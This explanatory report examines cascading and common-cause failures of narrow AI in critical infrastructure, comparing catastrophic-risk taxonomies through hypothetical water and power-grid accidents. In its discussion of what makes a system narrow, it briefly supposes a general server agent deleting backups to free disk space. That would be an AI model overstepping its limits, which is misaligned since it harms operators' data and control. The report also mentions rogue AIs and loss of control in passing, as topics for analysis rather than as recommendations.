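# Cascading Failures of Narrow AI Systems as a Catastrophic Risk

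## What is meant by a cascading failure of narrow AI systems?

A cascading failure of narrow AI systems is a chain of breakdowns in which an AI program with a single job, such as driving a car or forecasting electricity demand, fails by accident and the systems that rely on it fail in turn. Engineers have studied cascades in power grids for decades. Researchers who work on catastrophic risk worry that, as such programs run more of our grids, roads and waterworks, one of these chains might spread far enough to do serious harm across the whole world. Some of the confusion about the idea arises because authors use "cascade" and "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes.

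### Narrow AI, autonomy and infrastructure

A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task and lacks general competence. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger gave playing games and driving cars as typical abilities, and noted that a narrow system can outperform humans in its domain. "Narrow" therefore refers only to a system's range of tasks. The general-purpose models of 2026, which write code and plan trips with the same software, fall outside the term, although the distinction is less clear when a company uses one for a single fixed job.

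An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts on the world without a person approving each action. A system can be narrow AI without being autonomous. For example, a program that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand is narrow AI, but it is not autonomous if a dispatcher reads the prediction and decides which generators to start. If the prediction controls the generators directly, the same program becomes part of an autonomous system. A driverless taxi is both narrow AI and autonomous, as is a robot arm that uses a trained vision model to find parts on a conveyor belt. A safety switch that stops a factory press when a hand breaks a light beam is autonomous but contains no AI.

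Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long. Examples in Rinaldi's *Modeling and simulating critical infrastructures and their interdependencies* (2003) include the electricity grid, oil and gas, telecommunications, transport, water and banking. The term covers power stations, railway signals and waterworks pumps, but usually not a factory's robot arm.

### Cascades and common causes

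Fraunhofer's *Cascading Effect*, a glossary page from the German research organisation, gives several definitions of a cascade. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, defines it as the "uncontrolled successive loss of system elements" after an incident at any location. A definition that the page credits to Rinaldi and two colleagues requires the failure to spread between infrastructures: a disruption in one causes a component in a second to fail, which then disrupts the second. A blackout that spreads only within the grid is therefore a cascade under NERC's definition but not under theirs. This report uses the word for both kinds of spread, since the mechanism is the same. Its characteristic feature, according to Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, is that each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely.

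In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together without any of them causing the others to fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the term when two or more components fail or degrade within the same critical period because of a single shared cause and a "coupling mechanism", meaning whatever exposes all of them to that cause. Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure* gives the example of a collapsed bridge that blocks a road and a waterway and cuts gas, power and telephone lines, all at once.

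A hypothetical town illustrates the difference. It draws its water from two pumping stations, East and West. One power line feeds both stations, and one controller forecasts demand with a trained model and sets how hard each station pumps.

Suppose a bearing seizes at East. The controller raises West to full output to compensate, and an hour later West's motor overheats and cuts out. This is a cascade, because East's failure caused West's. Now suppose both stations are working normally, but it is a public holiday of a kind missing from the model's training data. The model forecasts almost no demand, so the controller idles both stations at breakfast time. This is a common-cause failure, because neither stoppage caused the other. A tree falling on the power line would cause another failure of this kind.

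A common-cause failure and a cascade can occur in the same event. The controller idles the two stations, the pressure drops, and the engineers override it and restart all the pumps together. The surge of current trips the power line, which also feeds the telephone exchange, so the engineers can no longer call the crew who could reset the line. Here a shared flaw starts a failure that then cascades into power and communications. *Cascading Effects of Common-Cause Failures in Critical Infrastructures* extends a risk model to events that combine the two, because empirical studies suggest common-cause failures can do as much damage as long cascades, or more.

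The distinction matters because spare capacity protects against coincidental breakdowns but does little against a fault in something the stations share. If each station independently breaks down one day in 100, both are down on one day in 10,000. If a shared controller also wrongly idles both on one day in 1,000, the town loses its water on about 11 days in 10,000. A third station would make a coincidence of breakdowns far rarer, but if it takes its commands from the same controller, the total falls only to about 10. An AI model that thousands of operators install is a shared controller on a much larger scale. The usual word for such wide reliance on one model, program or supplier is monoculture.

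### Four kinds of interdependence

In the invented town, the failure spread through connections that nobody had thought of as a single system. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted such connections into four kinds in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). They had real cases in mind, including the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis.

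Two infrastructures are physically interdependent when each needs something material that the other supplies, as with a railway and a coal-fired power station. A cyber interdependence exists when the state of an infrastructure depends on information sent through communication networks, as with the computers that control power grids or track railway wagons. Infrastructures are geographically interdependent when they are close enough for a single local event to affect them all. For example, if a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, the traffic above has no effect on the data in the cable, but an explosion would stop both. Logical interdependence covers all other cases, including those that arise from human choices, such as when low petrol prices lead more holidaymakers to drive and the roads become congested.

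The four kinds of interdependence overlap, as the paper acknowledges, and not all of them carry cascades. The explosion at the bridge, for example, is a common-cause failure rather than a cascade. Interdependence ordinarily means that two systems need each other, but the paper's definition of cyber interdependence requires only that an infrastructure rely on information, whether or not anything flows back. Narrow AI is connected to other systems mostly through cyber links, since its output is nearly always information, such as a forecast or a steering command. Driverless cars add a physical link, because a car that stops in the road blocks the traffic behind it.

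### Perrow's normal accidents

Connections alone do not explain why some faults stay small. The sociologist Charles Perrow took up that problem in a 1979 position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and then in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He named two conditions, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow at the time. Tight coupling means that there is too little slack or delay for anyone to step in. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the US agency for health care research, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a set time once it has begun. The invented town would be less tightly coupled if it had a water tower holding a day's supply. An electricity grid has much less slack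 because it has to match supply and demand from second to second.

Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in the long run where both conditions hold. He called them "normal" because they are inevitable, not because they are frequent. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) looked back on the book and insisted that an accident is normal only if everyone was also trying hard to play safe, a requirement people often forget. By that test, neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident. Fukushima's operator had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and complexity and coupling only made the result worse. He judged the 2008 financial crisis in much the same way. The test would also exclude a pile-up caused by a driving system that a company put on the road against its own engineers' advice, however complex the software.

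*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies the theory directly to AI. It argues that the more AI components a system has and the wider their role, the less its operators can understand it and the more normal accidents it will have. This is a plausible deduction from Perrow's theory, not a measurement. The paper also argues that decentralising a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising does the reverse, so a large organisation is left with either tight coupling or complexity. Perrow was more optimistic, believing that splitting a system into modules reduces both the dangerous interactions and the coupling. Whether it does probably depends on the modules. Separate controllers for East and West would remove the shared flaw, but they might start to work against each other.

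### How large a harm counts as catastrophic

None of these concepts implies a particular scale of harm. A cascade may leave only one street without water. Calling the risk catastrophic is a separate claim, and the literature has several standards for it.

The best-known figures for what counts as a global catastrophe come from a 2008 essay collection edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. On the book's website, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a global catastrophe must cause serious damage on a global scale. A disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses does not qualify, but one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses does, even if some region escapes unharmed. Bostrom and Ćirković chose not to set a cut-off between these figures. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, treated the upper pair as the threshold, which is the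 simplest way to use the definition.

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It sets no numerical threshold. It reserves "existential risk" for human extinction and uses "catastrophic incident" for a less severe disaster, one that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area". A long national blackout could well be a catastrophic incident. The Act also lists accidental threats from emerging technologies among its examples of global catastrophic and existential threats, so cascading failures of narrow AI systems are within its scope.

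Other authors require greater harm. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, require the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and use "global decimation risk" for the loss of a tenth. They admit that these percentages are partly arbitrary. Turchin and Denkenberger use the strictest definition, counting only human extinction or the end of civilisation and expressly excluding accidents with self-driving cars.

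The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal is included here to give a sense of the scale of harm, not as a case of AI failure. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E), describes it as the most severe on the continent's power system in over twenty years, yet apart from a brief disturbance in a corner of France, the rest of Europe was not significantly affected. The power was off for around ten hours in a region of some 55 million people, and officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths on that day and the next two with what a statistical model predicted for the same days in a normal week. It found about 167 more deaths than expected in Spain, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and detected no such rise in Portugal. Over the full week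 the Spanish excess was no longer clear, perhaps because some of those who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths, with a range that included zero.

Estimates of the cost differ more. Two days after the blackout, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Spanish business lobby CEOE expected a loss of €1.6 billion ($1.82 billion). CaixaBank Research later estimated the net effect on the quarter's output at less than €400 million. The comparison below uses the higher cost, the 167 deaths and a world population of 8.3 billion.

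| Standard | What it requires | Distance from the 2025 blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, too small to qualify | 10,000 deaths or $10 billion | 60 times the deaths, 5.5 times the cost |
| Future of Humanity Institute, large enough | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | 60,000 times the deaths, 5,500 times the cost |
| U.S. Code | Significant harm or setback to civilisation, worldwide | No number; the blackout was regional |
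| Kemp and colleagues, decimation | 10% of humanity, with severe disruption | 5 million times the deaths |
| Kemp and colleagues, global catastrophe | 25% of humanity, with severe disruption | 12 million times the deaths |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Extinction or the end of civilisation | 50 million times the deaths, for extinction |

So the worst European blackout in two decades did not reach the level that the 2008 editors ruled out as too small. Spreading the same event over more territory would not close the gap to 10 million deaths. The blackout of August 2003 was deadlier for its size. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review, cites about 90 excess deaths in New York City, which has about eight million people. At that rate, a worldwide blackout of the same length would kill roughly 90,000 people, about a hundredth of the 10 million. This estimate is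 crude, since death rates would surely climb if the power stayed off for weeks and no unaffected neighbour could send help. But it suggests that a global catastrophe would require a blackout that was long as well as widespread, and that also led to breakdowns in water, food or medicine.

### The chain of claims

An argument that narrow AI could cause such a catastrophe therefore has several parts. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, lay out a sequence of this sort for AI in general, from a first hazard to an existential outcome, and insist that each arrow in it needs its own evidence. Proof that AI systems fail, for instance, does nothing to show that their failures spread. For accidents with narrow AI the sequence comes down to five claims:

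1. A narrow AI system fails in a way that matters outside the system itself.
2. The failure spreads to other systems, through a cascade, a common cause or both.
3. Neither operators nor automatic safeguards stop the spread in time.
4. The resulting harm is global in scale.
5. Societies fail to recover.

The standard for catastrophe determines how many of the five claims an argument has to establish. The 2008 book's threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses requires only the first four, so a world that met it and recovered fully within ten years would still have been through a global catastrophe. Permanent collapse requires the fifth as well. The claims are not independent. In the invented town, the loss of the telephone exchange was a further step in the spread and also the reason nobody could stop it.

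## Where do lists of AI catastrophes place narrow AI failures?

Most published lists of AI catastrophes could include an accident with narrow AI, but few name it explicitly. Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 classification does, in a cell labelled "Accident in critical infrastructure", though they wrote little to support it.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's accident cell

The classification is a grid whose rows are levels of AI power. Present-day narrow AI comes first, followed by "robotic brains" such as more capable self-driving cars and home robots. Next is "young AI", which is slightly above human level and can improve itself, and last is "mature AI", which has taken over the Earth or spread through the galaxy. The columns show whose agency is behind the catastrophe. People can make a mistake, intend harm, or accept a small chance of disaster for profit. An AI can have bugs or the wrong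 goals. Several agents can trap each other in something like an arms race, and some catastrophes have no agent behind them. Turchin and Denkenberger chose these axes for practical reasons. They expect AI to grow more powerful with time, so a catastrophe's row suggests how long there is to prepare, and its column suggests where to aim prevention.

The infrastructure accident is in the first row, under human error. The grid also has a column for an AI's own errors and bugs, but they left it empty for present-day narrow AI. This seems to be because they hold programmers and operators responsible for low-level technical faults, and hold an AI responsible only once it has goals of its own. That rule is reasonable for assigning blame but less useful for prevention. For example, they cite the crash of an Uber self-driving car as a human error because the safety driver was not watching the road,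 but later conclude that the software's ability to recognise pedestrians clearly needs improving.

Turchin and Denkenberger's discussion of the dangers of narrow AI is mostly about malicious software and weapons. They cover failures of nuclear warning systems under a separate heading. Their closest argument to one about infrastructure accidents appears in a passage on viruses like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. They write that power generation, transport and food production once worked without computers but are coming to depend on them completely, so turning the computers off would leave people without food, heating and medicine. Nuclear plants and dams also become dangerous without intensive maintenance. A large enough failure might therefore cause famine and the collapse of technological civilisation.

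None of this requires a virus, but it supports only the claim that the harm would be enormous if everything stopped. It leaves open how an accident could stop so much at once and why nobody could restart it.

The omission is more awkward given the article's view that a narrow AI virus affecting a single domain would not cause extinction. The article argues that extinction would require many viruses at once, or one designed for maximum damage that reaches almost every computer. Even then, it says, people might avert the worst by switching off the most vulnerable systems. An accident would probably do less harm than such a virus because nobody chooses its targets. By the article's strict standard for a catastrophe, an accident would therefore have to disable several domains together to belong in the grid. However, the article presents the entries as "iconic examples" and leaves their relative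 probabilities to future work.

### The same accident in other schemes

Other authors sort AI catastrophes by other criteria, which are easiest to compare by applying them all to the same accident. Suppose the company that made the water controller in the invented town also sold it to 400 other towns. On the public holiday missing from its training data, the controller idles the pumps in all 401 towns at breakfast time.

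Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classifies AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. The cause can be a deliberate human act, a human mistake, the environment, or a change the system made to itself. Each can occur before or after deployment, which gives eight categories. The missing holiday is a mistake made before deployment. If a cosmic ray had flipped a bit in the controller's memory instead, the cause would be environmental and the time after deployment. Yampolskiy acknowledges that many problems fit more than one category. He also remarks that trading systems, nuclear plants and traffic lights are each one serious design flaw away from disaster for millions of people. Although this remark is about accidents, it comes in his section on AI that people make dangerous on purpose, which is his main worry, and it introduces a discussion of viruses and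 spyware. Turchin and Denkenberger also use accidents to introduce attacks.

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes an MIT database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Those figures are for the fourth version, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative announced in its *Repository Update* in December 2025. The team sorts every risk by cause and by type of hazard. They adapted Yampolskiy's matrix to classify causes because it was simple, comprehensive and much cited, according to the paper's 2024 preprint. They record whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether anyone intended it, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The pump failure is unintentional, but its timing category changes because Yampolskiy asks when the system became dangerous and the MIT team asks when the risk occurs. It is also unclear whether the controller or the people who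 trained it caused the failure. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of coded risks under "other" for the causing entity, and they concede that many risks arise from humans and AI together.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They describe the causes as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, which is close to Yampolskiy's list. The pump failure is an organisational risk, unless the vendor skipped its tests to beat a rival, in which case it belongs under the AI race. Of all these authors, they come closest to addressing cascades. They draw on Perrow's theory of normal accidents and argue that, because deep learning systems are not highly reliable, organisations should concentrate on keeping accidents from cascading into catastrophes.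 But the organisations they have in mind mostly build advanced AI rather than run infrastructure such as waterworks. Their examples include a leaked model, research that deliberately makes a model harmful to study it, and an accident at OpenAI in which a flipped sign in the training reward taught a text generator to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classifies risks by accountability. Its decision tree, modelled on safety engineers' fault trees, sorts them by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. Critch and Russell object that Yampolskiy's scheme presumes a single intention among a system's creators, which may not exist when many systems with different purposes interact. Their first type, diffusion of responsibility, covers such cases. Their example is the flash crash of 2010, in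 which trading algorithms from many companies together erased over $1 trillion from the value of the US stock market within minutes.

The pump failure involves a single vendor, so its type depends on what that vendor knew. It is "worse than expected" if a well-meant product did unforeseen damage, and "willful indifference" if staff had warned about holidays and managers kept selling the product. It could also be "bigger than expected". In discussing this type, Critch and Russell note that the right behaviour for an AI system depends on how many copies of it are running, which matters for monocultures. A bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park does no harm, but a million copies of it would create an unpleasant or even dangerous crowd. Similarly, a town without water can borrow tankers from its neighbours, but not when 401 towns run dry at once.

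The second half of the MIT scheme sorts risks by hazard into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The pump failure fits "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that do not perform reliably under varying conditions. However, the phrase "cascading failures" appears in the definition of a different subdomain, multi-agent risks, which only about five of the 74 frameworks (7%) mention. That figure may understate how much attention infrastructure gets, because Slattery and colleagues excluded frameworks that cover a single sector, so a detailed taxonomy of AI failures in power grids would not have qualified. The included frameworks lean towards language models and other generative AI. Thirteen are about large language models and 10 are about generative AI, while 27 do not define the kind of AI they mean.

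The most flexible scheme also shows the gap most clearly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one agent or several cause it, whether it develops linearly or through feedback and cascades, and whether it falls on outsiders. A competency dimension separates an AI that succeeds at something people do not want from one that fails at something they do want. The pump failure is easy to describe in these terms. It is an unintentional failure of competence that harms outsiders, and it becomes non-linear if the outages set off others.

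Chin then applies the dimensions to six widely discussed catastrophic risks, from weapons of mass destruction to geopolitical conflict. The summary lists four as "competent" and two as "variable", so none is a plain failure. Chin does not claim that the six are exhaustive, and chose three of them because leading AI companies already test for them, so the absence of plain failures probably reflects what people in the field discuss.

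| Scheme | Sorts by | Place of the pump failure | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | AI level and agency | Present-day narrow AI, human error, if the harm were large enough | A saboteur |
| Yampolskiy | Cause and time | By mistake, before deployment | A flaw that arrives in a later update |
| Slattery and colleagues, causes | Entity, intent, time | Unintentional, after deployment | Little, though the entity is unclear |
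| Slattery and colleagues, hazards | Type of hazard | Lack of capability or robustness | Controllers that upset each other |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Source of risk | Organisational risks | Rivalry between vendors |
| Critch and Russell | Accountability | Bigger or worse than expected | Warnings that the vendor ignored |
| Chin | Seven dimensions | Describable, but absent from the six risks | Not applicable |

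Different schemes also put the same real event in different categories. Critch and Russell treat the flash crash as a case of diffused responsibility, while Chin uses it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because traders handed the market over to algorithms over years and it then fell within minutes. Both descriptions are fair, since the schemes address different questions, mostly about how accidents start. It is hard to predict from an accident's origin how far it will spread or how long recovery will take, and other classifications put those first.

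The overlap causes problems when people assign numbers to the categories. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the 24 MIT subdomains. The panel gave each one more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with cost-effective safeguards. These figures are not estimates for infrastructure accidents. The highest-rated category, dangerous capabilities, covers harm from misuse, misaligned goals and plain failure of the AI system, so it may include some accidents. Utilities are also grouped in one sector with shops and warehouses.

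The threshold for catastrophe is also much lower than Turchin and Denkenberger's. More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counts as catastrophic, and so does civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. On that scale, the Iberian blackout of 2025 would rank as "severe", one step below catastrophic.

### What makes a system narrow?

All of this assumes that one can tell a narrow system from a general one. Turchin and Denkenberger describe current narrow AI as AI that does not improve itself, and they discuss human-level AI without that ability in the same chapter because many of its risks would be similar. This distinction works less well in 2026, when companies use general-purpose agents, which can plan and carry out many kinds of work on a computer, for jobs that once went to specialised software. An agent that runs a company's servers but cannot retrain itself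 would count as narrow, even if it could also draft a contract or plan a holiday.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a more current distinction. It separates developers of general-purpose foundation models, developers of specialised systems for a particular application or industry, and deployers, who put AI systems into products and services. These categories fit a company that trains its own load forecaster, but a company that builds somebody else's foundation model into a control-room product could be a specialised developer, a deployer or both.

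"Narrow" might describe the model, the task somebody gives it, or the permissions it holds. A load forecaster, a robotaxi and a general agent that administers servers are good examples for testing each definition.

If "narrow" describes the model, the load forecaster is narrow because it can only predict demand. The robotaxi's driving software is narrow too, though Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a robotic car has goals, subgoals and a model of the world that includes itself. The server agent is general. This definition matches ordinary usage and helps predict how a system will fail. The forecaster can only be wrong about demand, whereas the server agent might do something nobody had considered, such as deleting the backups to free disk space. But suppose the utility replaces its forecaster with a general-purpose model that reads the same data and sends the same number to the same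 system. A wrong number would have the same effect as before, yet the accident would no longer count as a failure of narrow AI.

Defining "narrow" by task solves that problem, because the task has not changed. One system predicts, one drives and one keeps servers running, so all three look narrow. But a task is what the operator wants done, and in an accident the system has often done something else. "Keeping servers running" also has no clear limits, since it can involve writing code, changing passwords or emailing a supplier.

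A system's permissions are the best guide to how far its mistakes can spread. A forecaster that reports to a dispatcher cannot act at all, while one that controls the generators directly can do a great deal. A robotaxi steers a single car, although its owner may be able to change thousands of cars with one update. The server agent might have permission to restart one program or full control of a data centre. Defining general AI by its permissions would be absurd, though, because the forecaster would become general AI once an engineer connected it to the generators.

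It therefore seems best to use "narrow" only for how a system is built and to state its permissions separately. A general agent with very few permissions is the borderline case. If it can only restart one program, it has about as many ways to harm the outside world as a purpose-built script, and its accidents are reasonable evidence about narrow systems. This holds only while the agent's permissions stay that limited, and an administrator who sets up its account carelessly could give it access to the whole data centre. A load forecaster given the same access by mistake would still be unable to change passwords.

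### Is a separate category worth having?

Critch and Russell sensibly hold that a taxonomy of risks is useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Covering every case isn't enough, because sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would do that without helping anyone.

A category for narrow AI accidents is fairly useful for choosing interventions. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that methods for controlling superintelligent AI would mostly not apply to narrow AI, which depends on people. Chin matches capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) to systems that are dangerous when they succeed, and work on trustworthiness to systems that are dangerous when they fail. A capability evaluation would find nothing alarming in a load forecaster, because the danger is that it will forecast badly on an unusual day.

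The people responsible for prevention also differ. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed assigned developers of general-purpose models high responsibility for nearly all 24 risks. The pump accident may involve no such developer, and prevention would then be up to the vendor, the waterworks and their regulator.

Another argument is that narrow AI systems already exist. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they discussed. Load forecasters and robotaxis can fail without any further breakthrough. Chin cites a paper that argues for spending on "peripheral systems and savant software" ahead of hypothetical superintelligence. This claim about priorities needs evidence on how bad the accidents could get, because a hazard that exists today may still be small.

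The argument against a separate category is that it overlaps with older ones. If the controller used a handwritten timetable that omitted the same holiday instead of a trained model, the same 401 towns would have no water in the morning. Yampolskiy's trading systems and traffic lights were examples of software control in general, not of AI. "Narrow AI accident" may just be a newer name for a software failure, unless learned models fail in different ways or are harder to check and correct.

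Cyberattacks also overlap with narrow AI failures. An intruder at the vendor could idle the same pumps through the same controller, and the engineers would not know that morning whether an attack or a holiday had caused the shutdown. Manual controls would help them in either case. Saeri and colleagues faced a similar problem. They place harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, and harm that could equally come from an accident under dangerous capabilities, but they accept that the two categories overlap in practice.

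These objections are convincing against treating narrow AI accidents as a separate quantity of risk, because adding their probability to those of blackouts, software failures and cyberattacks would count some events two or three times. They are less convincing against using the category to decide who should do what. Someone has to test the controller on unusual holidays before 401 towns depend on it, and a team that looks only for intruders or broken pumps is unlikely to think of that.

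## Should such risks be classified by cause, by spread or by recovery?

Turchin and Denkenberger's grid, like most lists of AI risks, classifies accidents by who or what causes them. Other researchers classify them by which systems break down, how the breakdown spreads and whether people can recover. A hypothetical accident helps to compare these approaches.

A vendor supplies 60 grid operators in 25 countries with a model that forecasts the next day's electricity demand. Each operator's software uses the forecast directly to schedule power stations. One weekend the vendor sends all 60 an update that mistakenly treats rooftop solar panels as if they kept working for an hour after sunset, so it forecasts too little early-evening demand on clear days. On Tuesday the sky is clear over 20 of the grids, and all 20 run short of power at dusk. Seventeen get by on reserves or by cutting off a few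 districts for two hours. The other three black out completely. By morning the batteries in the phone masts there have run out, so engineers struggle to reach each other, and the restart takes four days.

This accident is hard to classify by cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, according to who or what is mainly responsible. Nobody misused the model, and it had no wrong goal. That leaves systemic risks, where Grey and Segerie put cascading failures across infrastructure. But they describe responsibility for systemic risks as spread over many actors, and this accident began with one vendor's mistake. They also list accidents separately, as something that makes every kind of risk worse.

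### Critical systems and global spread

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the threat around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate either. A system is critical if disturbing it enough could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. For example, an asteroid impact becomes a global catastrophe if nobody can deflect the asteroid, its dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the lack of sunlight ruins food production for longer than people can cope.

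The critical systems range from physical and biological ones, such as the human body, to technological ones, such as food supply and health care. Avin and colleagues group the spread mechanisms into global natural processes, replicators such as viruses, and human networks such as air travel. Prevention can fail at any level, from a single person to the international system.

In the invented accident, the blackouts threaten the food and health systems that depend on electricity. The spread mechanism is the human network through which the vendor distributes software. Prevention failed twice, because the vendor never tested the update on clear evenings and the operators installed it without comparing its forecasts with the old version's.

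Separating the parts shows that only the flaw spread around the world, while the blackouts stayed within three grids. Avin and colleagues note that a regional crop failure falls far short of a global catastrophe unless something spreads it, and the same is true of three regional blackouts.

The scheme is most useful for finding remedies that work against several threats. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way of producing food without it would help after any of them. Similarly, an operator that can schedule its power stations without the model has some protection against a bad update, a cyberattack on the vendor and a broken data link. Avin and colleagues add that a remedy that works against several risks is not necessarily a priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost also matter.

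They did not apply the scheme to an accident like this one. Their table of eight example scenarios includes only weaponised AI, and it omits the third part, prevention and mitigation, because that would split each scenario into many smaller ones. Without it, a careless update and a sabotaged one would occupy the same cells.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

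existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness within human systems, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. An earthquake is a risk only where buildings or institutions are in an earthquake zone and cannot withstand it. Liu and colleagues give the terms no units, so nobody can calculate a risk with the formula, but it shows that reducing any one factor reduces the risk.

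Suppose the vendor had sent the update to three operators a week before the others. On a day when a third of the grids had clear skies, on average one grid would have run short instead of 20. The mistake and the operators' dependence on the model would have been the same, but the exposure would have been a twentieth as large.

Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them. Some, such as needing food, are part of being human. Others are passive, arising from a failure to act, or active, arising from careless action, and a few are deliberate. Liu and colleagues class centralised, homogeneous electricity grids as an active vulnerability. In the invented accident, the lack of a second forecast is passive, while 60 operators' decision to rely on the same model is active. A regulator would have to require something new to address the passive vulnerability and restrict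 an existing practice to address the active one.

The formula fits an earthquake better than it fits the update. Liu and colleagues define a hazard as external, but the update came from the power industry's own supplier, so it could count as either the hazard or part of the vulnerability.

Liu and colleagues mainly claim that a society can be so fragile or exposed that a minor hazard is enough to destroy it. They call such endings "boring apocalypses" because nothing spectacular causes them. The historical collapses they cite make this plausible, but most of these ended a single civilisation while others carried on. Liu and colleagues respond that formerly separate civilisations have now merged, so a collapse could be global. They also admit that attempts to reduce vulnerability can create new risks. For example, if all 60 operators bought their backup forecasts from the same second vendor,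 they would share a new weakness.

### Amplification and latent risk

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) keeps hazard and vulnerability, treats exposure mostly as part of vulnerability, and adds amplification and latent risk. Amplification is the process by which a hazard causes far more harm than its direct impact. In 2021, for instance, one container ship stuck in the Suez Canal cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk is risk that lies dormant until conditions change.

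One illustration of the trade-off behind amplification uses 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. A shared forecasting model probably has a similar trade-off. It can learn from the data of 60 operators, so it should make fewer everyday mistakes than 60 separate models would, but a bad update reaches all 60 operators.

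In the invented accident, amplification began after the three grids went dark. The blackouts disabled the phones, and without phones it took longer to restore power. The latent risk had been building for years. Suppose the operators had gradually laid off the staff who could forecast demand without the model. This would have saved money and caused no trouble as long as the model worked. If the vendor then needed a month to find the mistake, the operators would have no good way to schedule their power stations in the meantime. Arnscheidt and colleagues warn that growing complexity is often irreversible because people lose the knowledge and equipment that older methods required.

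They identify three trends that make the world more vulnerable: more connections, less diversity and greater reliance on advanced technology. They accept that all three also help to absorb small shocks. They infer from how such systems behave, rather than from measurements, that the trends make global catastrophe more likely and potentially worse. They also concede that concentrating on the global system can hide the responsibility of particular actors, such as the vendor in this case.

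### Four levels of AI systemic risk

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) applies the concept of systemic risk, from the study of banking crises, to AI and distinguishes four levels at which AI can create such risk. The invented accident is at the first level, but small changes to its details would move it to the others.

| Level | How the risk arises | Version of the accident |
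|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many users depend on one model | All 60 operators receive the faulty update |
| Several models | Different models fail together, for example because they learned from similar data | Ten vendors train their models on the same faulty solar records |
| Model and platform | A model on a large platform creates feedback loops | Forecasts move prices on an electricity exchange, and the prices change demand |
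| Model and institution | A high-stakes institution builds a model into its decisions | A regulator obliges operators to follow the forecast |

The second level is the most useful addition because it shows that buying from different vendors may not provide real diversity. The third fits electricity less well, since Hacker and colleagues mainly have social media and search engines in mind.

They use four criteria to decide whether a risk is systemic: the scale of the harm, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether the harm may be irreversible, and whether complex connections let it spread unpredictably. The accident meets the second criterion if the grids are neighbours, because they cannot then import power from each other. Irreversibility is less clear, because the vendor can withdraw the update quickly but any deaths in the blackouts are permanent.

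Hacker and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced general-purpose models. They warn that this may overlook smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure. The forecasting model fits that description. However, they tested their own criteria on discrimination, false statements by chatbots and environmental damage, so it is not yet known how well the criteria work for blackouts.

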